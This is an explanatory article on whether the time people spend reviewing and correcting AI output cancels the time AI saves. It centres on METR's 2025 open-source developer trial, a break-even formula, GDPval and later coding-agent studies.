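# Does reviewing and correcting AI output erase the time it saves? METR's 2025 developer trial and later studies

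## How checking and fixing can cancel the time AI saves

Generative AI tools write code, reports, spreadsheets and other office work in seconds or minutes. A person still has to review the output by reading and testing it, correct whatever falls short, and sometimes discard it and do the job by hand. The net saving from AI, which can be negative, is the time a task takes by hand minus all the human time it takes with AI, including review and correction.

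Studies of AI at work disagree about how much time it saves after checking and correction, and whether it saves any. One view is that checking erases the savings. For example, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research institute METR in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools. A second view is that people finish sooner even when the time spent reviewing and correcting is counted. A third is that AI saves time for the person using it, but the savings shrink when colleagues must review the work and the firm must ship it.

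Much of the evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) write in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that software is useful to study because it passes through a well-defined sequence of stages, and researchers can measure output at each one.

### From task to release

Software work usually starts as an issue, a written description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate version of the code where changes don't disturb anyone else. While writing and testing, the developer saves related changes in small bundles called commits, and can undo any of them later. When the work looks finished, the developer submits it to colleagues for review as a pull request.

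A colleague then reads and tests the changes to check that they are correct, run fast enough and follow the project's style. The author makes any changes the colleague asks for, and someone merges the pull request into the main body of code. From time to time the project packages its merged changes into a release, a numbered version for users. Not every project follows all these steps. Becker and colleagues note that some have a single contributor, and some merge changes without review.

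Each of these steps takes human time. The author has to understand the issue, write the code, test it and later answer the reviewer's comments. The reviewer has to understand code that someone else wrote, and somebody has to prepare the release. An AI tool does part of the writing, but the author must now describe the task to it, wait, and read the output. How much of the writing it does depends on the tool. Autocomplete tools, which came early, suggest the next lines as the developer types. Coding agents edit files and run commands over many steps toward a given goal, and the most autonomous ones produce entire pull requests. Demirer and colleagues point out that a person still has to review those pull requests before they can be merged.

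### The accounting

Start with the author alone and a single task. Let

- *h* be the time the task takes by hand,
- *p* the time spent prompting the tool and waiting for it,
- *r* the time spent on review of its output,
- *s* the share of outputs worth keeping,
- *c* the correction that a kept output needs.

The author tries the tool once. If the output is worth keeping, the author corrects it; if not, the author does the task by hand from the beginning. The expected time with AI is then

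p + r + s·c + (1 − s)·h

The first two terms fall due on every attempt, good or bad. In return, each output worth keeping replaces *h* minutes of work with *c* minutes of correction. Subtracting the expected time from *h* gives the net saving:

s·(h − c) − (p + r)

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share, the fraction of outputs that must be worth keeping before the tool saves any time at all:

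s = (p + r) / (h − c)

If prompting, waiting and review together take longer than *h* − *c*, the break-even share is above 100% and using the tool loses time no matter how good its output is.

In this invented example, a task takes 120 minutes by hand. With AI, prompting and waiting take 15 minutes and review takes 20. Half of the outputs are worth keeping, and each of those needs 30 minutes of correction. The second and third rows each change one number.

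| Case | p | r | s·c | (1 − s)·h | Time with AI | Net saving | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 20, s = 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 110 min | 10 min | 39% |
| r = 35, s = 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 60 | 125 min | −5 min | 56% |
| r = 20, s = 0.8 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 83 min | 37 min | 39% |

Adding fifteen minutes of review turns a small saving into a small loss, even though the tool is just as good. The largest item in the first two rows is the expected hour of work by hand after a failed attempt, which is why raising *s* to 0.8 helps so much.

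If half the outputs are worth keeping, the tool stops saving time when review takes 30 minutes. A developer who needs 29 minutes gains a minute, and one who needs 31 loses a minute. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, found the same kind of jump in a more general model, where the worker also chooses how hard to check. The worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so it is best to delegate always or never. A slight difference in the ability to catch errors can therefore make it right for one competent worker to always delegate and for another with the same tool never to do so.

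*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from real work in 44 occupations, uses nearly the same formula with measured values. It assumes that an expert reviews one draft from a model and redoes the task by hand if the draft is not good enough. It sets *c* to zero and uses for *s* the share of drafts that graders rated better than a human expert's. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and review took 109, which puts the break-even share at roughly 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the experts slower (0.87 times their unaided speed). The small model o4-mini was just above break-even at 29.1%, for a speed of 1.02 times, and GPT-5 reached 39% and 1.12 times. GPT-5 on its own produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts, so review and redoing took up nearly all of the apparent gain.

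Repeated attempts do not help when the tool is weak, because each new draft needs another review. When Patwardhan and colleagues let the expert keep asking for new drafts, GPT-5's speedup rose to 1.39 times, but GPT-4o's fell to 0.46.

These figures are calculated from separately measured parts; nobody timed the whole workflow. The standard for *s* is probably too strict, since graders who looked again at GPT-5's losing drafts most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human's. In the opposite direction, *p* counts only the model's running time and leaves out the time a real worker would need to write the brief, which the benchmark supplies. The models are also old, and better ones raise *s* but do not by themselves shorten review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that if an expert reviews every output for 109 minutes, even an instant and flawless model cannot make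 a 404-minute task more than about 3.7 times faster.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the author's time. A colleague's review takes time too, and review time has grown at some firms that adopted AI tools. Suppose that in the first row of the table, the reviewer needs 12 minutes longer for the AI-assisted pull request than for one written by hand. The author still saves 10 minutes, but the team loses two. METR's trial could not have detected such a loss, because Becker and colleagues counted the author's working time before and after review, but not the reviewer's.

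Faults that someone finds later are harder to account for, because skipping review makes the time saved look larger. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six. By the formula, the second analyst has saved 84 minutes, even though the brief going to the client still contains both wrong figures. Lijo proposes measuring the extra faults that reach users alongside the time saved, then working out how much time a fault must take up before the tool stops saving time overall. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each fault takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

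Review time also depends on how reliable people think the tool is. In Lijo's model, a worker who needs five minutes on average to find a fault, and who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does, can save about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the consequences of missed faults are counted. The exact numbers depend on an assumed curve for how quickly checking finds faults, but under any such curve, trusting the tool too much never leads a worker to check more or miss fewer faults. Huang and colleagues show that even without misplaced trust, a worker who is poor at catching errors may rationally hand the task over and barely check it, because the employer bears much of the loss.

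Doing other work while an agent runs lowers the break-even share. The formula counts all of *p* as time spent on the task, but a developer can answer mail or start a second agent while waiting. If 10 of the 15 minutes in the example are waiting, and the developer spends them on other useful work, the first row falls from 110 minutes to 100 and the break-even share from 39% to 28%. This overlap already makes task time hard for researchers to measure. In a February update on its later experiment, METR (2026) reported that some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they often did unrelated work while waiting for the agent. In a small analysis of its own staff's work with a coding agent, METR (2026) found the largest estimated time savings for the person who ran the most agents at once, though with only seven people this result is only suggestive.

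Some tasks would not have been done without AI. A researcher asks an agent for an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand and gets it in an hour. The formula counts almost two days saved, but the researcher would never have spent those two days. The task actually added an hour of work, which has to be weighed against the value of the dashboard. METR cites an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in which such tasks made up 27% of the work staff did with its model Claude. When one METR employee reviewed eight of their own pull requests, three and a half fell into this group.

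### Hours of labour, days of waiting, and amounts of output

Review time can mean labour, the minutes a reviewer spends reading and testing, or waiting, the hours or days a pull request sits in a queue. Software researchers usually measure waiting. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), for example, defines latency as the time from a pull request's submission to its closure, and first response time as the time before the first reviewer comment. Both include nights, weekends and the reviewer's other work. If a colleague starts reviewing a pull request the morning after it was submitted and approves it 20 minutes later, the review takes 20 minutes of labour but adds most of a day of waiting.

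The effort reviewers spend on a change and the time it waits for approval need not rise or fall together. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) uses the number of reviews and comments as a proxy for reviewers' attention, partly because that number tracks the size of a change more closely than time to merge does. Firms have reason to care about both. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews*, a guide for its engineers, puts the team's speed above the individual developer's and gives reviewers at most one business day to respond to a request. If an AI tool saves an author an hour but the change still waits overnight for review, the delivery date may not change. A firm that shortens its review queue delivers sooner without saving any labour. A longer wait for approval therefore does not by itself show that checking has used up the time saved.

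Studies also differ in whether they measure time per task or amount of output. METR's trial measured time per task, on tasks that developers listed before each was randomly assigned to allow AI or not. Other studies count commits, pull requests or releases. Demirer and colleagues do this in an event study, which compares developers before and after they adopt a tool with similar developers who had not adopted it. Counts are easy to collect in huge numbers, and they capture work that people do in parallel. But Becker and colleagues point out that counts can rise with no gain in productivity, because developers may write wordier code with AI or split the same work into more pull requests. A real time saving may also leave the counts unchanged, because a developer who finishes the day's tasks an hour early may go home instead of starting another.

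Even a careful measure of the time AI saves depends on which tasks are counted. In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to complete four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, which is a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer still splits the day evenly and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken 12 hours before, so measured this way the gain is 50%. The increase in the value of the work is between these two figures, provided the engineer divides the day sensibly. If AI instead cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the two time measures give gains of 67% and 200%, and the true gain is 124% under METR's assumed measure of value.

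Self-reports show a gap in the same direction. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The respondents were a convenience sample, and they were estimating their own gains, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the same people reported a much smaller gain in value than in speed.

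## METR's 2025 trial and the case that checking erases the savings

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterward they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

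### The design

The developers worked on their own projects and on tasks they wanted to do anyway. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They included the Haskell compiler GHC, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

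Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could not use even AI autocomplete on the other tasks. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked, including on changes that a reviewer requested.

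The list came before the coin flip, which matters because developers who already knew whether they could use AI might have picked hard tasks for AI and easy ones to do by hand. The difference in time would then have reflected the tasks. The list doesn't fully determine how much work goes into a task, though. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks lost less time than the others, so extra work probably didn't cause the slowdown.

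### The slowdown and the forecasts

A plain comparison of averages gives a larger slowdown, 34%. Part of this was bad luck with the coin. Developers had forecast that the tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes by hand, against 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that compares tasks of similar expected length:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The effect of AI is exp(β) − 1, or 19%. Dividing out the difference in forecasts lowers the 34% to about 22%. The logarithms probably account for most of the remaining drop to 19%, because they give less weight to a few very long tasks.

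METR puts the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, at a 2% to 39% slowdown. The interval is somewhat wider when the analysis also accounts for chance in which developers took part. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but little evidence of how much.

Almost nobody expected a slowdown. The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists, who forecast a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts, who forecast 38%. The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they could tell which tasks suited it better. It did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most. Their predictions of how long tasks would take also correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

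Two participants have suggested why AI felt faster. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, wrote on domenic.me that getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little intervention as possible was like a game, and more fun than writing near-identical code by hand. In Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*, Quentin Anthony, who worked on the model-training library GPT-NeoX, says that people remember the pleasure of solving a bug with AI and forget how long it took. Anthony was one of the four developers whom AI did speed up. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), AI cut Anthony's time by 38%.

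Knowing about the trial may make people more cautious in estimating AI's benefits. In the 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for how much AI raised the value of their work, and METR suspects that they had the trial's result in mind.

### Did review cause the slowdown?

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In a survey at the end, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. But Becker and colleagues also had people label what the developers were doing in screen recordings, and by this count reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of the time.

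The time labelled as review does not explain the slowdown on its own. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and clean-up. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take 108. Subtracting the time spent waiting for the model, another 4% of the total, leaves about 104. Review could explain the whole slowdown only if it took up at least 16% of the time with AI, and more than that if AI saved any time on writing.

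The 9% is a rough figure. It comes from 44 of the 136 tasks with AI, and the labelling started with the shorter recordings. Many developers also didn't record the small changes they made after a colleague's review.

More importantly, the 9% leaves out much of what people would ordinarily call checking. Running tests, trying out the program by hand and debugging had their own labels, whether a person or AI had written the code. So did writing prompts and discarding the result. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. Most of an hour like that would fall outside the 9%. In terms of the break-even formula, the 9% covers reading the output and correcting what the developer keeps, but misses most of the time spent on a failed attempt.

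Denicola describes a task that combined these delays. When asked to write tests for jsdom, the agent ignored conventions visible in the neighbouring files, so Denicola had to keep checking its work and rewriting the prompt. Eventually it produced three or four good tests in a row, then went bizarrely wrong, and Denicola had to restart it with the same prompt. The task took 4 hours and 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour. Denicola warns against reading much into single tasks, since some forecasts for work without AI were also badly off.

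The trial supports the view that checking erases the savings, but only if "checking" includes prompting, testing and starting again. It gives much less support to the view that reading and tidying AI code erased the savings.

### METR's explanations

Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five of them, none of it strong.

| Likely cause | Evidence | Main weakness |
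| --- | --- | --- |
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers expected AI to save time and still thought so afterwards, which may be why they kept using it | No test of whether developers with more accurate beliefs lose less time |
| Familiarity with the project | The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well or could do from memory | Ratings exist for only the second half of the tasks |
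| Large, complex projects | Developers described AI making unwanted changes elsewhere in the code | Mostly comments, plus comparison with other studies |
| Unreliable output | Developers rejected most suggestions and often made major changes to the rest | No measure of the total time lost |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers said AI behaved like a newcomer, for example by editing the wrong place | Comments only |

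Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and that they often suggested their own hypotheses to the developers in interviews. They found unclear evidence on ten other possible causes of the slowdown and evidence against the remaining six, which include outdated models and an unfamiliar code editor.

Familiarity is the explanation with the most direct support, because METR could test it by comparing tasks within the trial. It also fits the cases where AI helped. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes) for the first time estimated the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. An expert who already knows which line to change has much less to gain from AI.

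### Objections to the trial

METR randomized tasks, so the number of tasks (246) matters more than the number of developers (16) for judging whether AI slowed these particular people. Three quarters of the developers were slower with it. The small sample of developers matters more when applying the result to other developers. METR found participants through professional networks and by contacting active contributors, and developers who rely heavily on AI may not have wanted to give it up for half their tasks.

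Many critics have focused on the developers' experience with AI tools. The programmer Simon Willison has objected that these tools have a steep learning curve and that developers may be slower while they learn. Only 44% of the developers in the trial had used Cursor before. Two participants from the Haskell consultancy Well-Typed (2025) write that neither of them was experienced with AI tools for software development. Others were experienced. Burckhardt, for example, describes having early access to OpenAI's models in 2020 in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*.

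Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers with and without earlier Cursor experience. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use took about 25% less time with AI, which seemed to support the objection. But after publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks moves the estimated effect for developers with more than 50 hours of use to roughly zero.

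*On METR's AI coding RCT* also notes, in defense of the trial, that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. That is weak evidence, since the same developers misjudged whether AI was helping them. Denicola, who had little experience with coding agents, thought the short training was enough and doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown. None of this rules out a benefit from hundreds of hours of practice.

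A simpler worry is that the developers reported their own times. On the tasks where METR could check, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using the length of the screen recordings. The developers tracked their hours well enough, but they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI.

The developers also chose which tasks to list. They described these as normal work, but smaller than average, and Becker and colleagues don't know which way this biases the result. Short, well-defined tasks are easier for AI, but also for someone who has known the code for five years. Developers could also choose the order of their tasks after the coin flip, so they might have saved their best hours for the work without AI, though none reported doing so. Unfinished tasks probably don't explain the result, because the developers who completed everything they had committed to had a slowdown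 of 21%.

Some participants said the trial led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Those who experimented with it or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally, but the difference was inconclusive. Anthony told Engineering Enablement that the trial resembled everyday work and that he used AI about as much as usual. His explanation is the sunk-cost fallacy. After half an hour of failed prompts, a developer must either spend another half hour trying or admit that the first was wasted. Anthony's remedy is to give the model ten minutes to write a function, then write it by hand if that fails.

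The hardest objection to answer is that the trial used an unusual kind of software. Sean Goedecke praises the method in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, but points out that most of the projects were libraries and compilers, with unusually high standards for code. Becker and colleagues largely agree, and do not claim that their developers or projects represent most software work, or that the result carries over to other occupations. They also do not rule out that better prompting, more practice or newer models would make the same developers faster on the same projects. METR's repeat of the trial from late 2025 suggests a speedup, though selection effects make its size uncertain.

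The result also leaves out reviewers' time, so it applies to authors and not to whole teams. After review, authors spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes to work done with AI and 9 minutes on work done without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much clean-up does an agent's code need?

In the trial, developers could steer the tool as it worked. METR has also examined code that agents wrote alone, which gives a more direct idea of how much a person would still have to correct.

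METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff read 15 of the submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of defect: errors in the core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other code quality problems.

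METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge. For the four that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, a third of the time the whole task had taken by hand. On the overall figures, a developer who would need 78 minutes to do a task by hand would save time only if describing the task, waiting and reviewing the code took less than 36 minutes in total. A quick review would leave a real gain, but some submissions would need much more work than the average.

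These are rough judgments by people who did not write the original code, and nobody timed the clean-up. The agent was also basic and had no chance to respond to comments. Another prompt, such as a reminder to add documentation, might have been enough to fix some of the defects. Both projects also have strict standards, so the same code might need less work elsewhere.

METR repeated the exercise in March 2026 with newer models and the projects' own maintainers as reviewers. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether an AI has fixed a real software problem. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

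Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. METR thinks this makes the slowdown in its trial slightly less surprising. The models of early 2025 could pass the tests for 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own, but developers could not always use the code that passed.

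A rejected attempt in this study could still have been useful, because the agents had only one try, while a human author normally gets comments and revises. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The human versions of the changes averaged about 17 lines, against more than 500 in the August study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and poor code quality can leave a developer with corrections to make even when the solution works.

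## The case that savings survive checking

Before METR's trial, three randomized experiments had found gains from AI coding tools. The tools were simpler than today's agents and mostly suggested code as developers worked. In all three, the measured gain already accounted for at least some of the developers' own checking.

### The early experiments

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effect, on the smallest task. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave a random 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group took 56% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

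Timing stopped when the code passed 12 automated tests, so the measured time included fixing whatever the tests caught. But nobody had to maintain the code or get a colleague to approve it, and Peng and colleagues did not examine its quality. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, which rewarded only speed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered came from this single exercise.

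Unlike METR's developers, these programmers underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot had made them 35% more productive. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35%, so the Copilot users' estimates may have had little to do with their experience with the tool.

Google tested a harder task on its own engineers. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 of them to work with or without AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a plain-English request. The engineers had to edit ten unfamiliar files so that a fictional product would log its messages. They averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, the researchers estimated a time saving of 21%, with an interval from a 40%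 saving to a 3% loss. The measured time included the engineers' own reading, testing and debugging, but not review by a colleague.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments on ordinary work over several months at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. The companies chose at random who could use Copilot, or who could use it first. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero.

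A weekly count of pull requests includes the author's checking indirectly, because a developer who spends an extra hour checking Copilot's suggestions has an hour less for the next pull request. The 26% is therefore the gain after checking, provided that developers worked the same hours and put the same amount of work into each pull request. The count does not properly account for colleagues' time. If a reviewer without Copilot spends longer on a Copilot user's code, the reviewer's own output falls, which makes Copilot look better by comparison.

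METR's objection that counts can rise without a gain in productivity also applies here, though Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of its pull requests fairly stable. Their other measures are inconclusive. Commits rose by 14%, which could be chance, while builds (attempts to compile the code) rose by 38%. Developers may have run more builds because they were doing more work, or because they were accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether it worked. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture but didn't clearly change at Microsoft.

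Supporters of AI tools can reply that METR's first trial was an unusually hard test because its developers already knew their projects so well. The Microsoft data fit this explanation. More recent hires raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for longer-serving developers, although these differences could be due to chance. At Google, senior engineers seemed to benefit at least as much as junior ones, but none of them knew the code they were editing, so knowing the particular code may matter more than general experience.

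### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading among open-source developers. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR used the same basic design, so the measured times included the developers' own checking and correction.

METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is clear evidence of a saving, but the returning developers' interval excludes a slowdown as large as the original 19%. Lijo analysed the same data by total hours, which gives long tasks more weight, and put the returning developers' saving at 25%. Lijo draws no conclusion from the difference because there were so few returning developers.

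The new recruits' results are weak evidence against the idea that the first trial's large, mature projects caused the slowdown. If that idea were right, AI should have helped the new recruits more, because METR drew them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. But their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

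METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. As a result, the study probably lost some of the developers who expected to gain most from AI.

The same thing happened with tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. The full list takes 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial will measure no saving. The 47% is generous,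 though, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one developer finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the ones that would have taken longest, the average time without AI is too low, and the measured saving is too small. Reported times were also less reliable when developers ran several agents at once, but those errors could have made the saving look either larger or smaller.

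METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so a small correction for it might still be enough. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, and nobody knows how much they would have gained. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measured times. METR bases it partly on conversations with participants, and participants in the first trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them.

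*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Estimates for individual developers went as high as 25%. To see how much selection could matter, TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall saving to about 20%.

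That is a useful guess at what a strong selection effect could do, but only a guess. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap between the two kinds of task, and reports no confidence intervals. The missing tasks could also have benefited more from AI than any task in the data, as would the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

People's own estimates are much higher. In METR's 2026 survey, the median reported gain in speed was threefold. Looking back, respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The rise is consistent with the change between METR's two trials, but the figures themselves are doubtful, partly because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions.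 It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Gains outside programming

Outside programming, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark showed a speedup of only 1.12 times from using GPT-5, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The calculation assumes that the expert redoes every task where the grader did not prefer GPT-5's draft to another expert's work, which was 61% of tasks. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate a sample of the drafts that had lost, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

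If that sample is typical and experts redo only the unusable drafts, they redo about 18% of tasks, and the speedup becomes about 2.2 times. Lijo gets a similar range by varying how long corrections take. GPT-5's speedup ranges from 1.12 times if every failed draft needs a complete redo to 3.56 times if each needs only a trivial fix. Patwardhan and colleagues also don't count the time normally spent reviewing a human's work. If that review took 109 minutes, the same as reviewing a GPT-5 draft, the original speedup of 1.12 times would rise to 1.2.

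Other simplifications favour AI. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves out the harm done when a reviewer misses one. The detailed prompts also helped GPT-5, which did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length and left it to work out the missing context.

Experiments that both time people and grade their finished work avoid some of these assumptions. Lijo collects several, including a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang, consulting experiments by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and a study of physicians by Goh and colleagues.

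| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited the model | 25% less | Scores 30% to 34% higher |
| Consulting task chosen because the model did badly on it | 18% to 30% less | 14 to 25 percentage points more wrong answers |
| Physicians' cases | About two minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

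The first two rows are good evidence that savings can survive checking. People finished sooner and their work was better, so they had not simply skipped the checks needed to bring it up to standard.

The third row shows why measuring time alone can mislead. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each, but there was about one extra wrong answer for every four consultants. Lijo calculates that this saves time overall only if each extra wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to deal with, which is longer than the whole task took by hand. The consultants looked faster because much of the necessary correction had not yet been done.

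### Do better models need less correction?

Better models should leave fewer faults to correct, but the time spent looking for faults need not fall in proportion. Lijo's model of checking shows why. Suppose a draft contains a fault with probability q, and a worker needs κ minutes on average to find a fault that is there. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected fault is q·exp(−V/κ). A missed fault costs c minutes later, while one found in time costs R minutes to correct. Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it reduces the expected cost by more than a minute, so the worker should stop at

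V = κ · ln(q(c − R)/κ)

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. If one draft in ten is faulty, the worker should check for about 12 minutes. If one in a hundred is faulty, less than a minute is enough. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking by 11.5 minutes, until the rate reaches about 0.85%. Below that, checking takes more time than it saves.

This supports the view that savings grow as models improve, but it assumes that workers know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults. The amount of checking may also change less gradually in practice. When Lijo told an AI reviewer how often drafts contained errors, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, though nobody has shown that people behave the same way.

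Coding agents have become better at finishing work alone. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

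The higher an agent's completion rate, the longer people can spend checking its work and still save time. For example, suppose a task takes three hours by hand, a successful result needs no correction, and a person redoes every failure by hand. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves time only if prompting, waiting and review take less than 41 minutes in total. At 46%, the limit is 83 minutes.

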